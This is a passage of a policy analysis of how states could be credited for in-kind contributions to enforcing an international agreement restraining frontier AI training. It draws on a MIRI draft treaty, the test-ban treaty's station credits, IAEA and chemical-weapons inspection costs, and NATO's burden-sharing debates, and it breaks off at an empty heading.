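# Counting in-kind contributions to enforcing AI restraint

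## What enforcing AI restraint requires and why money is not enough

A restraint agreement is an agreement among states to limit the training or development of the most dangerous AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail what enforcing one would take. Enforcers would have to find the computers that can train such systems, inspect the buildings that house them, keep chips from buyers outside the agreement, and act against any government or company that trained or developed such systems anyway.

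Dividing that work among the members is a problem of burden-sharing, which means settling who bears which costs and duties of a common effort. International organisations usually solve it with assessed contributions, which are sums each member pays under an agreed scale. This model suits the enforcement of AI restraint badly because much of what enforcement needs would come as in-kind contributions, meaning staff, equipment, information, access or enforcement work instead of money. A state that supplies these will want credit, a recognised value that counts towards what it owes or must do. Somebody then has to decide how much credit to give for a week of satellite surveillance or a refused export licence.

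### Why large training runs leave traces

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, as data passes through it. This takes a very large amount of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ordinary computers are far too slow, so developers use thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. The usual standard for comparing these chips is the H100, from the American company Nvidia.

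*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its enforcement scheme on this dependence. The paper, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Its draft agreement of November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run of C operations on N chips, each doing r useful operations a second, takes C/(N × r) seconds, and the paper's figures imply that r is about 10^15 for an H100. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the limit, while 100,000 would take less than three hours.

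So a violator in a hurry needs many chips, which are hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Power on that scale requires substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and nearly all of it ends up as heat, which they can also detect. Scher and colleagues offer informed guesses, rather than trial results, about how large a site could stay hidden. They think that nobody could easily conceal one with 100,000 H100s and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult.

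The chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced processors, and it uses lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A handful of governments therefore have jurisdiction over nearly every new AI chip, though China has a domestic supply chain that already makes some notable chips.

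Neither advantage is permanent. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and enforcers who can probably find the larger site may well miss the smaller one. The draft restricts research into such algorithms for this reason, so someone has to monitor researchers too.

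### The chain from declaration to force

Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the daily work. Each party would first have to declare its chips. Within 120 days it would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility, and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, updated every 90 days. The state where the chips are located would do this work, using sales records, police powers and interviews with data-centre technicians. An appendix to the draft allows until the second year for clusters of fewer than 100 chips, which suggests that the 120-day deadline is optimistic.

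Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared cluster, so the burden would fall on the few places with chip factories. Taiwan is the most important of these, but its contested status makes it an awkward party to any treaty. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The producing states would also run the export controls. There would be a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members, and any sale of chip-making machines, even to a member, would need unanimous Council approval.

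The host state would allow continuous monitoring at the declared sites. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and re-running declared computing jobs to check the operator's claims. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. This is labour-intensive because current chips lack secure means of remote monitoring, and the drafters expect ideal ones to take two to five years to develop. They also warn that delay makes the task harder, because checking that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. They judged the former manageable based only on the models of August 2025.

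Inspectors at declared sites will not find a covert training run, meaning the training of a large model that is hidden from those entitled to know about it. The draft relies on members' intelligence services and on whistleblowers to find these runs, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. If a non-member is suspected, the draft encourages members to help with the search but does not require them to.

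Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and no party would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The Council must approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection in its own territory. That is probably part of why the draft emphasizes separate American and Chinese verification efforts, each with a right to everything the technical body learns.

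The last link is what the draft calls protective actions. Members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and could go on to cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The Council reviews these actions, which must be necessary and proportionate. Any member may take them, but in practice only a few states have the means.

Under Article III of the draft, members of the Executive Council fund the technical body's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale that the Council sets. At the outset, the United States and China would pay all of it, and every other party would owe nothing in cash. The article covers only the body's own budget. It has no rule for the satellites and customs officers that members would supply or the chip sales they would lose, and no way to credit these against assessed contributions.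 It also leaves open who pays for inspections.

### What money can and cannot buy

Four kinds of contribution recur along this chain: intelligence, hosting inspectors, export controls, and interdiction (stopping and seizing prohibited goods in transit). A member could do more of each with more money, but each also depends on something that funding alone cannot provide.

Interdiction has to happen at the particular harbours and airports that smuggled chips pass through. A distant landlocked state can pay for scanners in another country's port, but only that country's government has the power to open the containers. Similarly, only the host government can let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

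A spy network takes many years to build, and its value depends on sources who trust one service and would not talk to another. Some intelligence can be bought, and even publicly available satellite pictures show the power lines that serve large industrial sites. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body an intelligence arm. They called the idea unprecedented, and unnecessary because states worried about superintelligence will spy on one another's projects in any case. The second reason makes credit harder to assign because it raises the question of additionality, the part of an effort that goes beyond what the state owed or would have done anyway. If a government would have watched its rival's data centres without an agreement, it is unclear what the other members should credit it for.

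Export controls show most clearly why money is not enough. If the Netherlands licensed ASML's machines to a non-member, no amount of spending on inspectors by the other members would make up for it. They could in principle finance a second manufacturer, but China has been trying to replicate the machines, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a later defence of the draft, describes China's progress as slow. A second manufacturer would also weaken the control it was meant to secure, because the machines could leak from there too.

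Money can buy cooperation even where it cannot buy the asset. Members could compensate the Netherlands for ASML's lost sales, or pay a port state for every container it opens, and any workable scheme would probably include such payments. But the right price is hard to determine, because there is often only one possible supplier and so no competing bids to show roughly what the job is worth. That supplier's costs may be tiny (refusing a licence takes only paperwork) while the value to everyone else is enormous. The members therefore have to bargain over the price or accept a formula for it beforehand.

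### Who might stay away, and why contributors want credit

The MIRI team concedes that the burden could keep states from joining. Monitoring non-members is expensive, especially early on, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. Small countries have the most reason to hesitate because the costs are large relative to their economies and their intelligence services are smaller. The team proposes that wealthier parties provide technical assistance and share costs, with the United States and China laying much of the groundwork before smaller states join.

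The team gives no figures, and the worry doesn't quite fit the draft. A small state outside the Council would pay nothing towards the regular budget and would have no duty to spy on non-members. Its remaining duties would mostly be domestic, such as finding clusters, policing sales and receiving inspectors, and a country with few chips would have little of this work to do. There seems to be at least as much danger that small states will join, do the minimum and leave the rest to others. Credit for in-kind work is relevant to both concerns, because a poor state with a busy port could earn its standing through customs work it can afford, while a state that did nothing would earn no credit.

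Under the draft, only Council members have a bill that credit could lower, so most parties would need another reason to want credit. One possible reason is influence. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands and South Korea well, and a record of costly export controls would strengthen such a state's case for a seat.

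Access to AI is another incentive. Under the draft, only members may own or operate large stocks of AI chips, and the MIRI team adds that the coalition's computing clusters could be used for socially beneficial purposes. Both are offered as reasons to join, but neither depends on how much a member contributes after joining. An agreement could link the two by giving more computing time to members who contribute more. States would then have an equally strong motive to contribute and to exaggerate their contributions.

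Giving credit for in-kind contributions requires choosing what to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port state assigns 40 customs officers to stop chip smuggling, at a cost of $5 million a year, and that in one year they search 600 shipments and seize 900 chips. The officers and the $5 million are input measures, which record what the state puts in. The searches and seizures are output measures, which record what the effort produces. The outcome is the result the effort is meant to secure, here that no prohibited training takes place. Inputs, outputs and outcomes don't always change together. The next year, the same officers might seize only 100 chips, either because smugglers have given up or because they have found another port, and the state couldn't tell which from the number of seizures alone.

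### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than this. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission asked companies for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. A day later the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

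Three of those absentees signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which lists nine countries that signed on 9 November, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories committed to common evaluation methods, clearer accountability and sharing information about serious incidents. Some of that would be in-kind work, but it would not enforce restraint, because the declaration sets no limit on training. The Netherlands signed, but the United States, China and South Korea did not. Without those three, a coalition would lack most of the chip supply chain and the two leading developers.

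After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither agreement binds either government to train less. Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety.

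The United States already enforces export controls on AI chips, mainly against China. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Washington tightened the rules again in November. The same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A restraint agreement on MIRI's lines would bind those laboratories too, and would give China a seat on the council that runs it. The present controls are therefore evidence only by analogy, since they use the same licences and customs powers that a restraint agreement would need, but use them for one side's advantage. If the United States later asked for credit for these controls, it would have to explain which part it had not already been doing for its own reasons.

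## Hosting inspectors as contribution or compliance

The question of what a state would have done anyway also arises when it hosts inspectors. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres bears costs and may want credit for them. The other members can reply that, when it joined, it promised to admit inspectors. Arms-control negotiators have dealt with versions of this dispute for decades. Their answers are only analogies, but they specify who pays for what.

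### Obligation, additionality and benefit to others

Whether a state deserves credit for hosting inspectors depends on whether it was obliged to host them, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether hosting them serves anyone else.

Hosting inspectors can count as a contribution even when it is obligatory, since states are also obliged to pay their assessed contributions. Whether it should count depends on whether the members allowed for the duty when they divided up the costs. If they all had to give the same access at about the same expense, they could leave access out of the accounts, because the expenses would cancel out. With data centres the expenses would differ, because a country with fifty large sites would host inspectors all year, and a country with none might never host any.

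Whether hosting inspectors counts as additional depends on the baseline. Almost all hosting is additional compared with a world without an agreement, because few governments would otherwise invite a rival's inspectors in. But if the baseline is a world in which the state keeps its promises, required hosting adds nothing. Promise-keeping is the better baseline for credit, since otherwise every member would earn credit just for joining. Even a voluntary contribution can add little, as when a government lends inspectors a bench in a chip-testing laboratory it was already building for its own industry.

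A host gains something from being inspected. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verification lets a compliant state demonstrate its compliance. This gives its rivals a reason to keep complying as well.

On these tests, a state earns no credit for admitting inspectors to its own data centres on ordinary visits, because it owes that access and in return is assured that inspectors are visiting its rivals' sites. It does earn credit for access beyond what it owes. Under the MIRI draft, no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, so a state that agreed to a twenty-first would be contributing. So would a state that opened its sites for trial inspections before the agreement took effect.

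The host of a regional inspectorate or a test laboratory has a much stronger claim. It provides buildings, visas, guards and electricity for people whose work mostly concerns other countries, and unless the agreement assigned it the job, it had no obligation to do so. AI inspectors would especially need what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The parties would build and secure it together so that none of them could read the data inside. An inspected state would send in the true records of its computing, the inspectors would run their tests on them there, and only the results would come out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using such a place to re-run part of a data centre's declared work. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", so a state that helped to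 provide it would be supplying something scarce.

This host's contribution might not be additional. An international laboratory brings skilled jobs and standing, and physical control of the site may also be valuable. Harack and colleagues note that the location of crucial hardware affects how states see the possibility of one of them leaving the agreement. If a government would host the laboratory without receiving credit, the members don't need to give it any. They could find out whether any government would do so by inviting several to bid.

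### How the test-ban treaty gives credit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers a detailed precedent for crediting in-kind contributions. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but its Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO, has been building the network that would detect violations. By 30 June 2025 it had installed 301 of the 321 planned monitoring stations and certified 292 (CTBTO 2025). The states responsible for the stations own and operate them under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat.

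The organisation normally pays to build or upgrade a station, but a state can pay for the work itself and have its assessed contribution reduced. Paragraph 22 of Article IV, in the treaty text published by CTBTO, caps the reduction at 50 percent of the state's annual assessed contribution but lets the state spread it over successive years. To take invented figures, a state that owes $2 million a year and builds a $3 million station could deduct $1 million a year for three years and pay the rest in cash. The cap keeps some cash coming in from every member and limits how quickly a state can gain from an overstated claim.

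CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* sets out the claims procedure. Under Rule 4.3.05, a state must apply at least three weeks before the meeting that first considers the draft budget, and must include a full description of the work, a cost estimate and the expected start and finish dates. Under Rule 4.3.06, the Executive Secretary circulates the request to all other states at least two weeks before the meeting. The Executive Secretary then reports whether the work is in the draft budget, whether paragraph 22 covers it, and whether the state is paying its assessed contributions satisfactorily. A second review, before the meeting that adopts the budget, covers value for money. If the station is in another country, that country must confirm that it agrees to the work.

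After approval, the state still has to submit a detailed work plan before it starts and account for its costs every six months. When the work is finished, it settles the final cost with the secretariat. That cost sets the size of the credit and may not exceed the sum first approved unless the Commission allows it. The credit takes effect only in the assessment cycle after the secretariat has certified that the station works to the agreed standard.

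States have used the scheme. The UN's *1999 reduced assessments claims received from States Signatories* (1998), which lists the claims for a single year, runs to 25 pages. According to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*, Canada used the scheme to build a station in Manitoba that detects infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and France used it to build one in Madagascar. France also built stations in Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia this way, and the United States used the scheme for a station on its own territory, as CTBTO reported when it certified them. A state can wait years for its deduction. Canada built its station in 1998 and 1999, but the certification visit took place only in May 2001, so the deduction could not have started before 2002.

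Under the treaty, a state earns credit for building a station but not merely for hosting one. Côte d'Ivoire, Mongolia and Madagascar provided the sites for the French stations, but the reduction went to France, which had paid for the construction. A host can share the reduction only if the builder agrees and the treaty's Executive Council concurs.

The scheme is a swap in which the organisation gives up income roughly equal to what it would otherwise have had to pay for the station. This makes additionality much less of a problem. Checking that the station was on the agreed list and that the work was in the budget is enough, so nobody has to guess what Canada would have done without the treaty. Many of the stations are older than the treaty, including one in Texas that dates from an American test-monitoring programme of 1980. For these stations, the reduction can cover the cost of an upgrade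 but not the value of what was already there. A state that would have upgraded its station for its own purposes can still claim the reduction, but the organisation loses little because it needed the upgrade anyway.

Other help brings no reduction. France's atomic energy commission has lent the CTBTO a new detector for radioactive xenon, which is now used for training at a test centre (CTBTO, 2025). The loan is a voluntary contribution, and CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions Resources* describes such contributions as a supplement to the assessed ones. Paragraph 22 could not cover the detector because it is not at one of the treaty's stations. The network's 16 radionuclide laboratories, which analyse samples from the stations, are also ineligible for the reduction, and the organisation pays for the analysis instead. A laboratory that tested AI chips for inspectors could likewise charge for each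 test, so members would not have to value the building.

The treaty does not reduce a state's assessed contribution for hosting an on-site inspection. A state suspected of a nuclear test would have to admit the inspectors and assist them throughout their visit.

### Who pays for other inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the agency and the state each pay for their own duties. The agency pays its inspectors, and the state pays for keeping the accounts that the inspectors check. If a specific request from the agency causes the state extraordinary expense, the agency reimburses it, provided that the agency agreed to do so in advance. The agency also pays for any additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request.

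Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and, unless the convention's Executive Council decides otherwise, to verify their storage and destruction. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants are funded from the common budget. The reason may be that the weapons are illegal and would not need inspecting if their owner had not made them, while industrial chemical plants are lawful and inspectors visit them to reassure everyone.

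Most data centres under a restraint agreement would resemble the chemical plant, because members could lawfully own the chips and would use most of them for harmless work. An operator who wants to train a model just below the legal limit is closer to the weapons possessor, because only that operator's choice makes the extra scrutiny necessary. Following the chemical-weapons precedent, the members could fund routine monitoring from the common budget and charge operators for the written approvals that the MIRI draft requires for such runs. Neither arrangement would credit the host state with a contribution for admitting inspectors.

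### What hosting AI inspectors would cost

The largest burden of hosting inspectors is probably the risk to the host's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which organisations with large computing clusters would declare their models' weights, training code, and training and usage data, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. Inspectors would test this material through technology meant to prevent them from copying it. One such technology, confidential computing, is already built into some AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

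Harack and colleagues argue that how much a host loses from an inspection depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors see beyond what they need, and what foreign intelligence services have already found out. If a rival already knows everything that a visit would reveal, the host gives away no secrets by allowing it. At the other extreme, they cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware. A government that puts its AI chips inside a military base has chosen to put more of its secrets at risk during inspections, and the other members have no reason to give it extra credit for that choice.

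Companies' secrets matter as well as governments'. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors could, for example, check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. That would expose much less than a search of the whole site, but it relies on monitoring equipment that has not yet been perfected.

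Inspections can also interrupt computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a regime they consider sufficient for declared sites. Operators would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. Shutting the whole facility would be the last resort. Baker and colleagues also list temporary pauses among the possible responses to ambiguous findings. A pause could easily cost more than the inspectors do. For example, using invented prices, a site that rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $14.4 million in a three-day pause, while twenty resident inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year.

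Some losses would continue even when nothing was wrong. Scher and Thiergart favour, among other methods, limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups can be used to answer users' questions but cannot be combined efficiently for a large training run. This limit would also hamper permitted work that needs fast connections between the groups.

Inspectors can start work with today's technology, but physical inspection is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes placing full-time auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. There is a precedent in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work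 in their own country. A government that hosted a rival's auditors would probably want its own staff to escort them and its own security officers to check their equipment. Scher also suggests that officials from a researcher's home country might oversee interviews, which would take up more of the host's time.

The burden of hosting would change over the life of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that closer physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready, so hosts would carry the heaviest load in the early years. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices attached to existing equipment might take only months of focused work to design and install. Such devices could later relieve hosts of some visits. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, more actors can commit one and enforcement becomes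 more expensive. Members who set a value on hosting at the start would therefore have to revise it. They would also have little guidance, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave out commercial and sovereignty frictions, which are much of what a host would want credit for.

### Admitting inspectors but restricting what they see

The test-ban treaty lets a host state restrict inspectors' access to protect national security and confidential information unrelated to the inspection, but not to hide a violation. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. The inspectors must report what access they received and what alternatives they were offered.

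Such a report would give the members of a restraint agreement a factual basis for reducing a host's credit, although the test-ban treaty does not use it for that purpose. Giving 90 percent of the credit to a host that opens 90 percent of a site would be a mistake. Suppose the site has 10,000 H100s and the closed tenth holds 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about twelve days, so inspectors who had seen the other 9,000 still could not rule out a covert training run.

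The discount for closing a room to inspectors should depend on how much doubt remains about the chips inside. If power measurements convinced the inspectors that the chips were switched off, the host could keep its full credit, because it had protected a secret without weakening the inspection. If the doubt remained, the host would deserve little credit. Applying a discount to every closed room would also push states to expose legitimate secrets, and it would fall hardest on those whose data centres also do military work.

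All this applies only to access that the state did not owe, such as the twenty-first challenge inspection. Required access earns no credit, and restrictions on it that leave the doubt in place raise a question of compliance. If they were treated as a small deduction from the state's credit, it could avoid inspection by accepting the deduction. There is little experience of how far states would take such restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has yet done so.

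### Whether to pay hosts anyway

Even if ordinary hosting is only compliance, members might choose to pay for it, partly because the burden is so uneven. AI chips are concentrated in a limited number of countries, and good enforcement would concentrate them further. Scher and Thiergart favour centralising them because verification could then succeed with fewer governments taking part. The governments hosting the chips would receive nearly all the inspectors, on everyone's behalf.

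Compensating hosts could also encourage states to join. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement needs commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI computing, because any of them could misuse its chips or rent them to someone else. A medium-sized country with a few foreign-owned data centres may see little benefit in joining, especially if customers would pay extra for uninspected computing. Paying such a country for the disruption caused by inspections may well be cheaper than pressing it with sanctions.

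The objection to counting hosting as a contribution is that it rewards the states that create the need for inspection. The states with the most chips would receive the most, although they pose most of the danger and already profit from the chips. Countries with no data centres would help to pay them. A host that earned credit for each site inspected would also gain by spreading its chips over many small sites, which are harder to monitor. The chemical-weapons rule avoids this by making possessors pay.

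This is a strong argument against crediting hosts for each inspection, but it doesn't rule out every payment. The members could copy the IAEA and reimburse only extraordinary expenses caused by their own requests, within limits agreed beforehand. If a challenge inspection halted a data centre for three days and found nothing, compensation would pay for the members' shared mistake without rewarding the host for owning chips. It might also make the members choose sites more carefully. They could also help a host move scattered chips into fewer buildings, which would make inspection less work.

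Crediting hosting costs against assessed contributions would be a poor way to make these payments under the MIRI draft. The United States and China, the only parties that would owe contributions at the outset, would also host many of the inspectors. If both deducted their hosting costs from what they owed, the technical body would have less money and would still have to pay smaller hosts in cash.

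## Measuring spending or measuring results in NATO

The test-ban treaty's members can credit a state for building a monitoring station because they have already agreed which stations they want and each station has a final bill. Most in-kind contributions are not agreed in advance and have no final bill. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states that treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Its members contribute mainly by maintaining their own armed forces, and no invoice shows how much of that effort benefits the others. They have argued for decades over whether to count what each government spends or what its forces can do. Members of a restraint agreement would have to settle the same question for the work of inspectors, customs officers and intelligence services.

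### The spending guidelines

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each ally should spend 2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. At a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government pledged to move towards 2 percent within ten years and to spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment, including related research and development. Without the equipment guideline, an ally could have reached 2 percent just by raising salaries.

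Even a spending target needs detailed rules. NATO's published definition of defence expenditure includes retirement pensions and research projects that never lead to equipment, but not civil defence. Spending on coast guards and police forces counts only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment, can operate under military command and could realistically deploy abroad. Military aid from one ally to another counts only towards the donor's spending.

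At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies set a new target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. The declaration from NATO (2025) splits it into two tiers. Allies will spend at least 3.5 percent on core defence, under the agreed definition, and on meeting their capability targets, the forces NATO's planners ask each ally to provide. They will also "account for up to 1.5%" for things such as protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the defence industry. Each ally must submit annual plans showing a credible path to 3.5 percent, and the allies will review the balance of spending in 2029.

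The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Bang for the Buck* (2026) points out that the broader tier has no agreed accounting definition, so the 5 percent figure adds a measured quantity to an unmeasured one. This gives each ally wide discretion over what to count. But allies can count only "up to" 1.5 percent in this tier, so they cannot stretch it to make up for a shortfall in core defence. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 allies are expected to reach 1.5 percent in 2026, but only five are expected to reach 3.5 percent. The smaller target may simply be easier to meet, but the loose definition probably helps.

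### Output measures, mostly secret

NATO also measures results. Deni (2023), in *We don’t really know which NATO allies are pulling their weight*, counts eleven burden-sharing metrics, two for inputs and nine for outputs. According to Schuette (2021), in *Toward a meaningful metric*, the output benchmarks include the percentage of an ally's forces that it can deploy and sustain on operations, its progress on its capability targets, and its contributions to NATO's operations and command structure.

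*Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part 2* (Becker 2017) describes the four-year planning cycle that produces NATO's capability targets. The allies first agree on the number, scale and nature of the operations they want to be able to conduct. NATO's military authorities work out the minimum forces for those operations, and the allies then discuss which of them should provide what. An ally that wants to refuse a target must persuade at least one other ally to support its refusal. In later rounds the allies examine one another's progress, but they cannot enforce the targets, and Schuette describes the results as patchy.

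Most of NATO's output data is secret, partly because admitting that some forces are less ready than their government claims would embarrass that government and help Russia. The published figures can be hard to interpret. In 2024 NATO announced that it had 500,000 troops at high readiness. Tony Lawrence of ICDS, an Estonian defence research centre, noted that it was unclear how many could move within ten days, how many would need months, and how many were European. Denmark and the Netherlands have published unclassified summaries of NATO's reviews of their forces, and Lawrence urges other allies to do the same.

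### The case for counting spending

The great merit of a spending guideline is that anyone with a country's budget and GDP figures can check whether the country meets it. In *Redefining NATO Security Investment*, Daniels and Hicks (2018) want NATO to move beyond the 2 percent guideline, but even they think it appealed to governments as a simple and verifiable signal of political will.

Becker, then an adviser at the United States mission to NATO, argues that spending is also a good guide to capability. He plotted allies' defence spending against the deployability of their forces and found a correlation. He compares spending to the height of a college basketball player, which matters but does not settle how good the player will be. The correlation does not prove that more money would make a particular ally's forces more deployable, because a government that takes defence seriously may both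 spend more and organise its forces better. Spending can still serve as a rough sign of which allies are doing their share. But if allies make spending a target, a government can raise it without improving the organisation that made other countries' forces deployable.

Becker also argues that the 2 percent guideline, an input measure, helps NATO's planners by making the capability targets, an output measure, work better. The allies linked the two in 2014, so a government that spends less than 2 percent finds it hard to get another ally's support for refusing a target.

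Allies have spent more since 2014. Three of the 27 with armed forces met the 2 percent guideline that year, seven of 29 met it in 2022, and all 31 met it in 2025, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The average share of defence budgets spent on equipment rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025.

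Fear of Russia probably explains more of this than the guidelines do. European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 percent in real terms in the eight years after the Wales summit, and by 54 percent in the three years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. CSIS's *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing* finds that the allies closest to Russia increased their budgets fastest, with spending in the Baltic states up 134 percent since 2022. The 2 percent threshold also seems to have mattered. DW, the German broadcaster, lists ten allies that reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent of GDP, among them Belgium, Canada, Spain and Italy. This clustering is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it could reflect either real spending or careful accounting.

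### The case for counting results

Critics object first to the ratio itself, because it can change without any change in defence. Advanced economies shrank by 5.9 percent in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund figures that Schuette cites. An ally spending 1.9 percent of GDP before a contraction of that size would have passed 2 percent without spending any more. Conversely, Daniels and Hicks note that Poland and Romania expected to meet the guideline in 2017 but missed it because their economies grew faster than forecast.

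The same money also buys different amounts of capability. Schuette reports that European Union members operate 178 different major weapon systems, compared with 30 in the United States, and 17 types of tank, compared with one. Each type needs its own parts and training. A government can also spend on things that do little for its allies. In 2018 Greece met the guideline, but Daniels and Hicks found that most of its spending went on salaries and pensions. They note that the equipment guideline only partly deals with this, because a government can meet it by subsidising its own arms industry or buying prestigious weapons that NATO does not need.

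Spending is also a poor guide to whether a government will use its forces or put them at risk. Deni compares Greece with Denmark, which looked like a laggard because it spent an average of only 1.23 percent of GDP on defence from 2014. At the height of the war in Afghanistan, Denmark supplied 0.56 percent of the allied troops there, slightly more than its 0.51 percent share of all NATO forces. Greece supplied 1.2 percent, although it had 3.34 percent of NATO's forces. Danish troops fought in the south, which saw some of the heaviest fighting, and had one of the highest casualty rates per head of population. Greek troops served mainly at Kabul's airport and in medical facilities. Their work was necessary, but counting troops would not distinguish it from the Danish contribution.

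To find out whether these two countries were exceptions, Deni examined 24 allies with troops in Afghanistan in August 2011. If an ally met either the 2 percent or the 20 percent threshold, Deni expected its share of the force there to be at least as large as its share of all NATO troops. If it met neither, Deni expected a smaller share. Sixteen allies fitted these expectations. Seven others had met at least one threshold but sent less than their share. Deni also found that spending as a share of GDP did not correlate strongly with troop numbers in Afghanistan, in the Kosovo peacekeeping force or in the units that NATO has stationed on its eastern flank since 2017.

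These correlations are weaker evidence against Becker than they seem. They compare spending as a share of GDP, which does not depend on a country's size, with a country's share of the total force, which does. A tiny ally that spent 2 percent of GDP and sent half its army would still supply only a small part of the force. Size may also explain why an ally's share of total NATO spending was the only input that correlated strongly with contributions in Afghanistan and on the eastern flank. Deni's count of 24 allies is a fairer test because it compares each country's contribution with the size of its own forces, and in that count the spending thresholds were a correct guide in two cases out of three. Becker and Deni could also both be right, because Becker measured deployability, which is the ability to send troops, while Deni measured troop contributions, which also depend on willingness.

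Output measures also have weaknesses. Daniels and Hicks admit that readiness has no standard definition, and Lawrence observes that NATO now leads fewer and smaller missions abroad than it once did. With fewer missions to join, an ally may contribute less even though its forces have improved.

Before the Hague summit, Spain's government argued that it could provide everything NATO had requested for 2.1 percent of GDP, Janes reported, while NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, was convinced that it would have to spend 3.5 percent. Spain obtained an exemption from the new target. If Spain does meet its capability targets for 2.1 percent, measuring its contribution by spending will have penalised it for efficiency. If it falls short, its allies may find out only years later, from reviews that the public cannot read.

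### An outcome that hardly varies

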